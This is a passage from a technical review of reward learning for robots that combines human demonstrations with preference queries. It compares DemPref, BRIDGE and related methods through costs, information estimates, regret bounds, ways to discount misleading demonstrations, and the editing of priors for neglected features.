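| Lunar lander | 25 | 11 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Reaching arm | 10 | 4.5 minutes | 12 minutes |

Some of this time goes to giving the demonstration, including setting up and learning the controls. Palan and colleagues report that training the reaching arm took about 30 minutes of human time. If that includes the waiting, the 15 queries took about 18 minutes, leaving 12 for everything else. The 10 queries that a demonstration saved on this task would also have taken 12 minutes. Some of the remaining time presumably went on instructions that people would have needed anyway, so the demonstration may still have saved a little time. But a learner that skipped the demonstration and asked twice as many queries might have taken about as long on this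 task.

Demonstrations save less time when computers are faster. If the software can pick a query almost instantly, for instance from a pool prepared in advance, skipping a query saves only the time it takes to watch and answer it. To save time overall, the demonstration on the reaching arm would then have to take less than about 4.5 minutes, including practice. This is realistic for someone who already knows the controls but doubtful for a beginner. The practice also helps if the same person later teaches the robot other tasks.

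A minute with a joystick may also be more tiring than a minute of watching videos, so comparing time alone can miss some of the effort. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* assigns a cost of 20 to a preference query. It assigns teaching a skill by demonstration a cost of 50 for an experienced teacher, 100 in the middle case and 200 for a novice who finds it very burdensome. One demonstration is then equivalent to 2.5 to 10 queries. With these costs, the first demonstration is clearly worthwhile on driving and the lunar lander, but a novice would only break even on the reaching arm. However, the costs are assumptions for a simulation, and they apply to teaching a robot new skills, which may take more effort than showing it one preferred motion.

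### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly not repeated the comparison between a demonstration-based prior and a uniform one. *CRED* starts only from a uniform prior, and Merker and colleagues start only from demonstrations. Even in the "Uninformed" condition of their user study, the learner uses the demonstrations, but without correcting them. A simulated demonstrator provided the demonstrations, and the 12 participants only answered queries.

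The closest recent comparison is in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025). Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first learns to imitate an expert's demonstrations. It then collects preferences, but searches only policies (rules for choosing actions) that behave similarly enough to the imitation. Unlike DemPref's prior, this is a hard limit on the search.

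Experiments compared BRIDGE with preference learning without demonstrations in two small discrete environments and two simulated control tasks, a reaching arm and a four-legged robot. They measured regret, the difference in true reward between the expert's policy and the learner's current best one. Regret measures usefulness better than alignment does because it ignores errors in the weights that don't affect behaviour. Across 20 runs per task, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret in all four environments. It also narrowed down the possible policies faster in the two environments where the size of the search was reported.

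These results support the idea that demonstrations give preference learning a head start, but they don't measure how many queries demonstrations save. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall from every round, so a learner that starts badly keeps a worse total even after it has caught up. BRIDGE also uses the demonstrations to learn how the environment responds to actions, which DemPref assumes the robot already knows. Some of BRIDGE's advantage may come from this.

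Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, asked a different question: whether a person who can give only a limited amount of feedback should give some of it as demonstrations. Demonstrations therefore count towards the limit. They first found how many preferences alone, and how many demonstrations alone, were enough for moderately good behaviour. They then gave their learner half of each amount. They simulated the feedback, ran each condition 16 times, and scored the resulting behaviour by its true reward.

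No single mix of feedback was best in every task. An even split of preferences and demonstrations worked best for a simulated running robot, while demonstrations alone worked best for a four-legged robot and for the lunar lander. On a grid with a cliff edge, the best mix also included examples of what not to do. Brown and colleagues call these results somewhat mixed and noisy, but note that combining preferences with demonstrations did consistently well.

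Their method learns from both kinds of feedback together instead of turning the demonstrations into a prior, so the result doesn't transfer directly to DemPref. It does suggest caution about the lunar lander result, where DemPref's saving was largest. A learner that gets near-perfect demonstrations from a simulated expert may have little need for preference queries, so the saving there may reflect the quality of the demonstrations more than the benefit of combining them with preference queries.

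An earlier simulation in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) had a much smaller budget of six interactions, and a demonstration counted the same as one answer. The robot had to carry a cup of coffee to a goal while either staying close to the table or avoiding a laptop. Splitting the six interactions between demonstrations and preferences led to higher regret than using all six for physical corrections, in which the person pushes the arm while it moves. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two preference queries worked best. Each demonstration used a sixth of the budget, which could have gone to a correction instead of another preference query.

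## Can the saving be guaranteed in theory?

No one seems to have proved that a demonstration saves a particular number of preference queries. A rough estimate is easy to calculate, though, and several theorems show that demonstrations help in closely related problems. Most of these theorems bound how much reward the learner loses rather than how many queries it makes.

### Counting in bits

The estimate divides the information in the demonstrations by the information in a typical answer:

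queries saved ≈ I(w; D) / information gain per answer

This estimate is exactly right in the version of the two-feature example where everyone cares equally about speed and clearance. A demonstration there provides 0.946 bits and the best comparison provides 0.473, so the estimate is two queries. The demonstration provides the same evidence as two comparisons, one between trajectories that differ only in speed and one between trajectories that differ only in clearance.

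Each additional feature of this kind adds 0.473 bits to the demonstration, provided that the robot has trajectories with every combination of features. The number of queries saved grows a little more slowly, because one comparison can vary several features at once. With three features, a demonstration provides 1.42 bits and a comparison in which all three differ provides 0.60 bits, so the demonstration saves an estimated 2.4 queries instead of 3.

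The total number of questions also depends on how precisely the learner has to know w. If it starts with no information about the direction of w and must estimate it to within a certain angle, the number of bits it needs is the base-2 logarithm of how many times larger the whole sphere of directions is than the region within that angle of the true direction.

| Largest acceptable angle | 3 features | 10 features |
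|---|---|---|
| 30° | 3.9 bits | 11.8 bits |
| 15° | 5.9 bits | 20.5 bits |
| 7.5° | 7.9 bits | 29.4 bits |

Each halving of the angle requires about 2 more bits with three features and about 9 more with ten. At a quarter of a bit per answer, that is about 8 more answers with three features and about 35 with ten. At the same rate, the 10 to 25 queries that a demonstration saved in simulation correspond to roughly 2.5 to 6 bits.

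If a demonstration brings a learner with three features to within 30°, it replaces about 16 answers. If the task needs only 60°, the demonstration saves only the 8 or so answers the learner would have needed to get there. If the task needs an angle smaller than 30°, the demonstration still saves about 16 answers, but the total required rises as the angle shrinks. At 7.5°, the demonstration replaces only about half of the answers.

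This is an estimate, not a bound. Since a binary answer provides at most 1 bit, a learner that needs 8 bits needs at least 8 answers on average without a demonstration, and at least 4 after a demonstration worth 4 bits. But the actual saving could be larger or smaller than the difference between these minimums, because either learner may need many more answers than its minimum.

The gain per answer also tends to fall during a session. As the belief narrows, the remaining candidates tend to differ only in how they rank trajectories with similar rewards, and people answer such questions less reliably. A demonstration mostly replaces the early, more informative answers, so dividing by the average gain over the whole session would overestimate the saving.

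### How BRIDGE limits the search

Macuglia and colleagues proved a theorem about BRIDGE, their algorithm that imitates demonstrations before asking for preferences. BRIDGE first uses n demonstrations to fit both a policy that makes the demonstrator's actions as likely as possible and a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions.

BRIDGE then collects all the policies that behave similarly enough to the imitation. It measures similarity by the Hellinger distance between the trajectories that two policies produce. If they produce trajectory ξ with probabilities P(ξ) and Q(ξ), then

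Hellinger distance² = 1 − Σ √(P(ξ) Q(ξ)), summed over all trajectories

The distance is 0 if the two policies produce each trajectory with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same trajectory. For deterministic policies, the squared distance is the probability that a run reaches a state where the two disagree. If 9% of runs reach such a state, the distance is 0.3.

The set contains every policy within a certain radius of the imitation. The radius shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling n halves the radius. Macuglia and colleagues chose the radius so that the set contains the demonstrator's own policy with high probability, such as 95%.

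BRIDGE collects preferences only between policies in this set. In each round, it estimates w from the answers so far and drops any policy that is, with high confidence, worse than another. From the rest, it picks the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain, whether the uncertainty is about w or about how the environment will respond. It runs each once, and the person chooses which trajectory they prefer.

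The theorem limits BRIDGE's regret. In each round, the regret is the expected reward of the best policy minus the average expected reward of the two policies that BRIDGE runs. Over T rounds, the total is at most

Õ(√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n γ_min))

The symbol Õ means the formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. The factor √T also appears in earlier bounds for preference learning without demonstrations. If total regret grows as √T, the average regret per round falls as 1/√T, so the learner keeps improving.

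The demonstrations reduce the first term through the factor √log(1 + T/n). With 100 rounds, that term is 15.5 for 10 demonstrations, 8.3 for 100, 3.1 for 1,000 and 1.0 for 10,000. Only the ratios between these numbers are meaningful, because the constants are missing.

The second term accounts for not knowing how the environment works. γ_min is the probability, at a given time step, of the rarest state-action pair that the demonstrator ever visits. If the demonstrator does something important in only one run in 1,000, the learner needs many demonstrations to see what happens next.

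### How strong is the guarantee?

For realistic numbers of demonstrations, the theorem's radius is too large to exclude any policy. In the smallest test environment, which has five states, four actions and eight time steps, the radius for 95% confidence stays above 1 until there are more than 100,000 demonstrations. No two policies can be more than 1 apart, so until then the set contains every policy. The experiment used two demonstrations. Even if the environment's dynamics were already known, it would take about 130 to bring the radius down to 1.

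The full theorem, in the paper's appendix, is also weaker than the short version. Some of its terms shrink only as n^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many demonstrations. In the same appendix, Macuglia and colleagues suggest that regret in a known environment could stay constant over time if the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. This suggestion comes from an algebra error that drops a factor of √T between two lines of a proof. With the factor restored, the number of demonstrations would have to grow as T².

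The theorem assumes that the demonstrator follows the best possible policy, so with enough demonstrations a robot could copy the demonstrator and never ask anything. The paper's bound on the error of plain imitation implies a regret of order T/√n over T rounds. When there are many more demonstrations than rounds, the first term of BRIDGE's bound is also about T/√n. The questions therefore improve the guarantee only once they outnumber the demonstrations.

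DemPref is well within that range, with one demonstration and 15 or more questions. But with n = 1 and T = 15, √log(1 + T/n) is about 1.7, so the formula gives no reason to think that a single demonstration lowers the upper bound on regret. Even if the bound were lower, the actual regret might not be.

The theorem doesn't show that the learner finds the reward weights any faster, because BRIDGE narrows down policies, and many weights can share the same best policy. BRIDGE may learn the weights more slowly. In the proof, the average features of any two policies in the set differ by at most a constant divided by √n, so the options become more alike as demonstrations accumulate, and comparing similar options provides little information. For example, if two equally likely candidate reward weights disagree about which option is better, each by a margin of 1.2 in reward, the answer provides 0.22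 bits with β = 1. If the margin is 0.6, it provides only 0.06 bits.

That trade is sensible for a robot that has to behave well while it learns, because the robot never shows the person a terrible policy. But the theorem does not directly apply to DemPref's experiments, because they measured alignment instead of regret.

### BRIDGE in the experiments

BRIDGE's lower regret in all four test environments is better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

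| Environment | What the learner controls | Demonstrations | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarMDP | movement between five connected states | 2 | 8 |
| Gridworld | movement on a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles | 10 | 10 |
| Reacher | a two-jointed arm that must reach a target | 20 | 50 |
| Ant | a four-legged robot that must walk forwards | 30 | 100 |

The version used for Reacher and Ant differs a lot from the algorithm in the theorem. It treats the environment as known, makes candidate policies by adding noise to the imitation policy, and keeps those whose average features are close to the imitation policy's, instead of using the Hellinger distance. Each question compares the current best policy with a random one from this set. The simulated person answers ten times per pair, so 200 rounds take 2,000 answers, far more than a real person would give.

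In these two tasks, the baseline, preference learning without demonstrations, still used them indirectly. It searched the same noisy copies of the imitation policy as BRIDGE, but without the filter. This probably made BRIDGE's advantage look smaller than it would against a learner that used no demonstrations.

Macuglia and colleagues also varied the radius on Reacher. With a large radius, BRIDGE did about as well as the baseline, because the filter removed little. Shrinking the radius lowered regret until the filtered set no longer contained any near-optimal policy, which no number of questions could correct. A demonstration-based prior that rules nothing out avoids this danger in principle.

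On Gridworld, they measured the share of candidate policies that stayed in the set. They also tested imperfect demonstrations by replacing 10% or 20% of the actions with random ones.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

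With clean data, the filter becomes useful somewhere between 20 and 80 demonstrations. When 20% of actions are random, 1,000 demonstrations are hardly better than 40. The main Gridworld experiment used 10 demonstrations and kept fewer than 50 of 500,000 random policies, so it must have used a much smaller radius or a different set of candidates. In both cases the radius was well below the theorem's and was in effect a design choice.

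### Bounds that allow for imperfect demonstrators

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hard limit with a penalty. Its learner also starts by imitating the demonstrator, but it may then adopt any policy, and the penalty grows with the policy's difference from the imitation. With n demonstrations, the learner needs a number of runs proportional to 1/(ε² n) to get within ε of the best possible reward, compared with 1/ε² without demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore halves the number of runs.

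*Demonstration-Regularized RL* also proved the same rate for a learner that infers the reward from preferences. It came before BRIDGE, which Macuglia and colleagues present as the first theoretical analysis of imitation followed by preference learning. Its learner collects preferences in one batch, on trajectories from the imitation policy, instead of choosing its questions one by one. The robot carries out the paper's runs without asking the person for feedback, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a saving in questions. The demonstrator no longer has to be perfect, but must still be close to optimal.

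The theorem closest to DemPref's use of a prior is in a simpler setting. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses one of K actions and receives a numerical reward. The learner forms its prior by applying Bayes' rule to an expert's earlier choices and the rewards they earned. It then uses Thompson sampling, drawing one candidate from its belief each round and taking the best action for that candidate. Unlike DemPref's, the paper's formula keeps the normalising constant, which is easy to compute for a short list of actions.

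The bound depends on m, the average number of different actions in the expert's demonstrations, and on the probability that the best action is not among them. If that probability is negligible, the bound consists of a main term, √(T m log m), and a smaller remainder. With 20 actions available, the usual bound is about 7.7√T. The main term falls to about 1.8√T if the expert's choices cover only three actions, and to zero if the expert always chooses the best action.

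Only the proof uses the list of demonstrated actions. The learner can choose actions outside that list, so it can still find the best action even if the expert never chose it. This is encouraging for demonstration-based priors because it shows that a learner can benefit from narrowing the search without permanently excluding any action.

Hao and colleagues describe the expert's competence with two parameters, β and λ. As in DemPref, β measures how carefully the expert chooses, while λ measures how well the expert knows the true reward. An expert with a low λ has a distorted estimate of the reward and uses that same estimate in every demonstration. If the expert also chooses carefully, the demonstrations repeat the same mistake, so one factor in the bound grows exponentially with β/λ.

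DemPref's model treats a person's errors as independent, so it has no equivalent of λ. A learner can estimate β from how consistent the expert's choices are, but Hao and colleagues point out that it can't estimate λ from a single environment, which provides only one instance of the expert's knowledge.

In simulations with 10 demonstrations and 1,000 rounds, the prior greatly reduced regret, and more competent experts reduced it further. A learner that used only the rewards in the demonstrations and ignored what the expert's choices implied gained very little. When the true β was 10, the informed learner still beat both alternatives if it assumed a value anywhere from 1 to 20.

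*Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) extended this work from single choices to reinforcement learning. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) then replaced numerical rewards with preferences between trajectories. Its learner starts from N old comparisons by an imperfect rater, so its prior comes from preferences rather than demonstrations. The bound covers only the regret of the final policy, which suits a robot that people train first and use later.

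The main factor in the bound is the square root of exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4), where N is the number of old comparisons and γ is the limit on the rater's error rate. With γ = 0.5, the learner needs eight times as many old comparisons as with a perfect rater to get the same reduction. This formula seems too optimistic for large environments, though. 200 comparisons provide at most 200 bits, while specifying the best policy for 1,000 states with two actions each can require 1,000 bits. So few comparisons could be enough only if the trajectories themselves contained a lot of information, for instance because a skilled person had produced them.

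### The price of a wrong prior

All these priors can be wrong. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a limit on what that costs. They compared Thompson sampling with the right prior and Thompson sampling with a wrong one. Over T rounds, the expected total rewards differ by at most

2 T² × TV × B

Here B is the largest possible difference in reward between the best and worst actions. TV is the total variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of candidates.

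T is squared because the wrong prior may change the learner's action in any round, after which the learner may see different evidence and lose up to B in each later round. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that, for the worst possible priors, only the constant in this bound can be improved.

This guarantee is weak for the number of questions a person would answer. The learner can't lose more than T × B, so the bound is useful only if TV is below 1/(2T), or about 0.03 for 15 rounds. In the two-feature example, the TV between the exact prior and the shortcut prior without Z(w) is 0.38, so the bound is useful for only one round. The bound also grows with the number of samples the learner takes from its belief before each decision, and a learner that calculates information gain usually takes many.

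A wrong prior matters much less in the long run. Simchowitz and colleagues note that the prior only needs to give the truth a tiny positive probability, because the evidence eventually outweighs the prior. DemPref meets this condition, but a person who answers 15 questions provides too little evidence for this long-run result to apply.

A more useful limit holds for a finite list of candidates. The learner's surprise at an answer is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to that answer beforehand. If the prior gives the true weights w a probability of p, the learner's probability for the whole series of answers is at least p times that of a learner given w. Its total surprise is therefore at most log₂(1/p) bits higher than that of the learner given w, however many questions it asks.

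In the original two-feature example, every candidate starts with p = 0.25, so the limit is 2 bits. A demonstration of Q lowers the limit to 1.2 bits for a person who wants speed, but raises it to 4.1 bits for a person who wants clearance and demonstrated Q by mistake. If the model of the demonstrator is right, the average reduction over all people and demonstrations is exactly I(w; D), here 0.47 bits. That average includes some people for whom the demonstration raises the limit, in this case by about 2 bits, or eight answers at a quarter of a bit each.

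This limit applies to the learner's predictions and doesn't ensure that its questions are informative. A learner that kept asking people to choose between two identical trajectories would predict their answers as well as possible but learn nothing about w.

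## What happens when the demonstrations mislead?

A misleading demonstration gives the true reward weights low probability under the prior. It also makes the queries that would expose the error appear uninformative, so the learner asks them later.

The two-feature example shows both effects. P is fast with a wide berth, Q is fast and close, R is slow with a wide berth, and S is slow and close. Suppose the person cares only about clearance, with weights of (0, 1), but demonstrates Q three times, perhaps because the joystick makes it hard to steer wide. With β = 2, each demonstration multiplies the odds favoring speed or closeness over clearance or slowness by e², or 7.39. Three demonstrations multiply those odds by 403, which leaves clearance and slowness with a combined probability of 0.25%.

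The question "Q or R" would expose the mistake, because only people who want clearance or slowness tend to pick R. But the learner assigns such a high probability to the answer Q that the question's expected information gain is just 0.005 bits, compared with 0.473 bits for "P or S", which separates speed from closeness. The table follows a session in which the learner always selects the question with the highest expected information gain and the person always gives the answer that fits their weights.

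| Answers so far | Belief in speed | Belief in clearance | Value of "P or S" | Value of "Q or R" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.473 | 0.005 |
| P | 87.9% | 0.2% | 0.214 | 0.005 |
| P, P | 98.0% | 0.2% | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| P, P, P | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| P, P, P, R | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| P, P, P, R, R | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.005 | 0.214 |
| P, P, P, R, R, R | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.005 | 0.473 |
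| P, P, P, R, R, R, R | 11.9% | 87.9% | 0.005 | 0.214 |

The first three answers are honest, but they make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion. The person picks P over S for its wide berth, but the learner attributes the choice to speed. "Q or R" becomes as valuable as "P or S" only after the third answer, and the table assumes that the learner then breaks the tie by choosing "Q or R".

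From there the learner recovers faster and faster, because each unexpected answer of R makes the next "Q or R" question more valuable. Three answers of R cancel three demonstrations of Q, but real answers are noisy, so the person has to pick R three more times than Q. This person picks Q by mistake about one time in eight, so reaching that lead takes about four questions on average.

The learner needs seven answers to reach 88% confidence in clearance. Starting from a uniform belief, it would have reached 86% after three. It might also never ask "Q or R". Under the earlier stopping rule, which requires a question to be worth more than 0.23 bits, the learner asks "P or S" once, gets the answer P, and stops with 88% of its belief on speed.

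Under the Boltzmann model, which treats the three mistakes as independent, someone who wants clearance would demonstrate Q three times in a row only about once in 4,700 attempts. If the mistakes have a common cause, such as the joystick, three are almost as likely as one, and the second and third demonstrations add almost no evidence. A learner that counted all three as one would leave a 12% probability on clearance and slowness instead of 0.25%.

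Bıyık and colleagues give a similar explanation for why three demonstrations helped less than one on the reaching arm. They say that extra low-quality demonstrations concentrate the prior further from the true reward. They list the risk of using too many demonstrations as one of the method's limitations and leave the best number as an open question.

### Trusting the demonstrations less

The simplest protection is to give demonstrations a lower β than answers. The next table shows how the belief after the same three demonstrations of Q changes as the demonstrations' β varies, with the answers' β fixed at 2.

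| β for demonstrations | Belief in speed | Belief in clearance | Value of "Q or R" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 47.6% | 2.4% | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 9.1% | 0.297 |
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.473 |

Lowering β from 2 to 0.5 does little harm if the person really does want speed, since the probability of the true weights falls only from 49.9% to 40.9% (0.3 bits more surprise). If the person wants clearance, the same change makes the true weights 74 times as probable (6.2 bits less surprise). The lower β also makes the query "Q or R" worth asking again.

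DemPref usually uses a β of 0.02 for demonstrations and an implicit β of 1 for answers. In the two-feature example, these values would make 50 ordinary demonstrations of Q count as much as one answer of Q over R. The right β depends on the units of the features, so this ratio may not be as extreme as it seems. If a designer switches from metres to centimetres without changing β, every score becomes 100 times as large and the demonstrations count 100 times as much. A designer therefore can't simply copy a β that works on one robot to another.

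Statisticians face much the same problem when they use an old study to help analyse a new one. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, for example, builds a prior from an earlier trial. The standard tool is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a₀ × initial prior(θ)

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters, and a₀ sets the weight of the old data, from none at 0 to full weight at 1. DemPref's prior has this form, because exp(β w·ΣΦ) is exp(w·ΣΦ) raised to the power β. If the learner includes the normalising constant Z(w), the match is not exact, since changing β also changes Z(w). The two kinds of discount still agree in the two-feature example.

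How large should the discount be? Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula:

best a₀ = d / (2ND + d)

Here d is the number of parameters, N is the number of old observations, and D measures how much the process behind the old data differs from the one behind the new data, in nats per observation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If D is 0, the old data should get full weight. Otherwise, they are never worth more than d/(2D) observations, however many there are.

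Suppose there are three reward weights and D is 0.5, so the cap is three demonstrations. With 3 demonstrations, the best a₀ is 0.5, and together they count as 1.5. With 30, the best a₀ is 0.09, and they count as 2.7. In DemPref, β stays the same however many demonstrations the person gives, so their total influence keeps growing. These numbers are only an analogy, because Reznik's formula assumes that samples are large and that the old and new data are of the same kind. But β should probably still fall as the number of flawed demonstrations grows.

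Reznik also shows that discounting all the old data works better than giving full weight to a small part of it, because the discounted data still average out some of the noise. That is an argument against Palan and colleagues' advice to use just one demonstration. Keeping all three demonstrations at a lower β might work better, unless they all repeat the same mistake.

The formula requires D, which nobody knows in advance. Reznik says an estimate that is right to an order of magnitude is enough, but his own expression for the loss supports this only when the error makes a₀ too small. The loss is 0.7 nats per parameter if a₀ is a tenth of its best value and 3.3 if it is ten times its best value. When D is uncertain, it is therefore safer to discount too much than too little.

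A learner could also estimate the discount during the session from how well the answers agree with the demonstrations. Statisticians have a version of this that treats a₀ as unknown. *ANPP* (2024) reports a proof that, with enough data, the estimate of a₀ goes to zero if there is any discrepancy between the old and new data. Reznik considers this correct, since a huge and slightly wrong old study should have a tiny a₀ and can still count for several observations. But the estimate also fails to reach 1 when the two sets of data agree perfectly, which wastes good data. With 15 answers, a learner probably couldn't estimate a discount precisely.

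### Fitting β to the person

A more direct approach is to measure how reliable the person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this with a calibration phase in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. The person receives a known reward function and gives feedback as if it were their own. For each type of feedback, the learner then finds the β that makes the person's responses most likely.

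One study simulated people with different values of β in grid worlds where the reward depended on the colour of each square. The learner fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known rewards, then used five more to infer an unknown reward. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than a default of 1, and about the same regret as the true β.

As in Reznik's formula, overestimating β did a lot of damage, while underestimating it did little. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side. They also prove that if the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises.

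Another of their propositions is wrong as stated. It holds that if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. The proof leaves out the normalising constant, much as DemPref's prior does. In the two-feature example, someone who wants only speed could demonstrate Q, because no trajectory is faster. At β = 2, Q has a probability of 44% under the true weights (1, 0) but 65% under (0.71, −0.71). So underestimating β is not guaranteed to be harmless, though the experiments still suggest it usually does less harm than overestimating it.

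In the Boltzmann model, mistakes are random, but people also make systematic ones. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who focused on the most intense moments of a trajectory, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for the third, and the fitted model often did much worse than one given the exact bias. This makes sense because β controls how much a demonstration counts but not what it is evidence for, so no positive value of β can turn a demonstration of Q into evidence for clearance.

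β also affects which type of feedback is worth requesting. One might expect a demonstration to be more informative than a comparison whenever the person is equally reliable at both, since it is a choice from far more options. Ghosal and colleagues found that this holds only for fairly reliable people. A noisy demonstrator often picks one of the many trajectories that reveal nothing, whereas the learner can leave those out of a comparison.

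Extending the two-feature example slightly shows the same reversal. Suppose everyone cares about both features, with weights of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1), and add four middling trajectories with features of (0.5, 0.5). Demonstrating a middling trajectory gives no information about the weights. At β = 4 people rarely demonstrate one, and a demonstration is worth 1.63 bits, while the best comparison is worth 0.87. At β = 0.5 they demonstrate one almost half the time, and a demonstration is worth only 0.045 bits, while the best comparison is worth 0.080.

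Ghosal and colleagues take this as evidence against the rule of starting with demonstrations, and they name the DemPref papers among those that follow that rule. Their criticism applies if the learner has to choose what to ask for. If the person has already given a demonstration, the learner loses nothing by using it, as long as β is low enough.

The researchers also tested the fitted β with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They made the controls slippery so that demonstrating would be hard. Fitting β helped with demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback. The study is small, and its baseline, β = 1 for everything, was easy to beat. DemPref already treats demonstrations as less reliable than answers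 to comparisons, although its designers chose the reliability values instead of fitting them to each person.

### Finding the features a person neglected

A single β discounts everything in a demonstration equally. But a person who carries a coffee mug well clear of a laptop and forgets about a bystander gives good evidence about how much the laptop matters and misleading evidence about the bystander. A β low enough to limit the effect of the misleading evidence would also discard much of the good evidence.

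Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace the single β with one for each feature:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ Φᵢ(ξ))

If βᵢ is zero, the person ignored feature i while demonstrating, and the demonstration contains no evidence about wᵢ. But someone who ignored a feature by accident behaves just like someone who doesn't care about it. In the formula, βᵢ = 0 and wᵢ = 0 have the same effect, so we can't distinguish them with any number of such demonstrations.

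The method looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next. If the person always stays about 40 centimetres from the laptop but anywhere from 10 to 80 centimetres from the bystander, they are probably considering the laptop and neglecting the bystander.

What counts as a large variance depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulate many demonstrators with different rewards. For each feature, they record the variance among demonstrators who care about it and among those who don't. For every possible set of neglected features, the learner then multiplies the set's prior probability by the probabilities of the observed variances under that set. It chooses the set with the highest product. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as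 the distance to an apple on the table.

This detects inconsistency rather than error. The person in the two-feature example passed close to the obstacle in all three demonstrations, so the variance in clearance is zero and the method would treat clearance as something they attended to closely. The same problem arises with features that the training layout barely allows to vary. The paper lists constant features as a cause of poor supervision, but their low variance tends to make them look well demonstrated. The method is therefore most useful for catching lapses of attention and least useful when habits or control problems make someone repeat a mistake.

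After the diagnosis, the robot in this first paper tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assigns a high β to the feature it named and a low β to the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

Twelve people gave a real Franka arm three extra demonstrations per task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the neglected feature. Without that guidance, the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse, by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far.

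Much of the improvement came from using separate values of β to indicate which features the learner should rely on. Without them, demonstrations given after an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the separate values, the conditions no longer differed significantly.

### Editing the prior

In a follow-up paper, the same team replaced the extra demonstrations with preference queries. The Gaussian that they fit to the demonstration-based prior has a mean for each weight and a precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix, so a higher precision means a narrower distribution). Merker and colleagues use the diagnosis to edit both, block by block:

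| Features | Mean | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | unchanged | inverse of the block's fitted covariance |
| Neglected | 0 | 0, which makes the prior flat |
| Irrelevant | 0 | λ for each feature |

The edit also removes any correlation between the blocks. To set λ, the researchers ask a language model ten times whether a feature matters to the task. If most answers are "no", λ is the share of "no" answers times the median precision of the well-demonstrated features.

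Suppose the demonstrations suggest weights of 0.5 for distance from the laptop, −0.3 for distance from the bystander and 0.2 for distance from an apple, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the true weight for the bystander is 0.5. The unedited prior gives that value almost no probability, because it is eight standard deviations from the mean. After the edit, the laptop's weight stays at 0.5, the apple's is close to zero, and the bystander's can take any value that keeps the weight vector inside the unit ball. Questions about the bystander then have the highest information gain, so the learner selects those.

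The edit addresses both harms by removing the false evidence and directing queries back to the right feature. The "Targeted" baseline addresses only the second harm. It keeps the flawed prior but selects the questions that reveal most about the neglected weights. If the prior already leaves little uncertainty about those weights, though, even the best such question is expected to reveal almost nothing, and the answers still have to outweigh the false evidence.

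Merker and colleagues tested the edit in two simulated tasks. In the kitchen task, an arm carries a utensil past a stove and a person, and in the table task it carries coffee past a laptop and a person. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The simulated person gave 10 demonstrations that completely ignored one or two of the relevant features. The researchers tried every choice of one or two ignored features, for 20 configurations across the two tasks, and ran each five times.

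Each learner's score was the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest. On average, the edited prior outperformed the standard demonstration-based prior by 13.0% after 5 questions and still by 11.3% after 10, so ten answers weren't enough to undo the effect of the flawed demonstrations. The largest gap was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

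A baseline that fitted a Gaussian without editing it did worse than the standard prior, so the gain must come from the edit. Another baseline, which pulled only the irrelevant features towards zero, helped, but less than the full edit. Much of the benefit therefore comes from removing what the demonstrations seemed to show about the neglected features.

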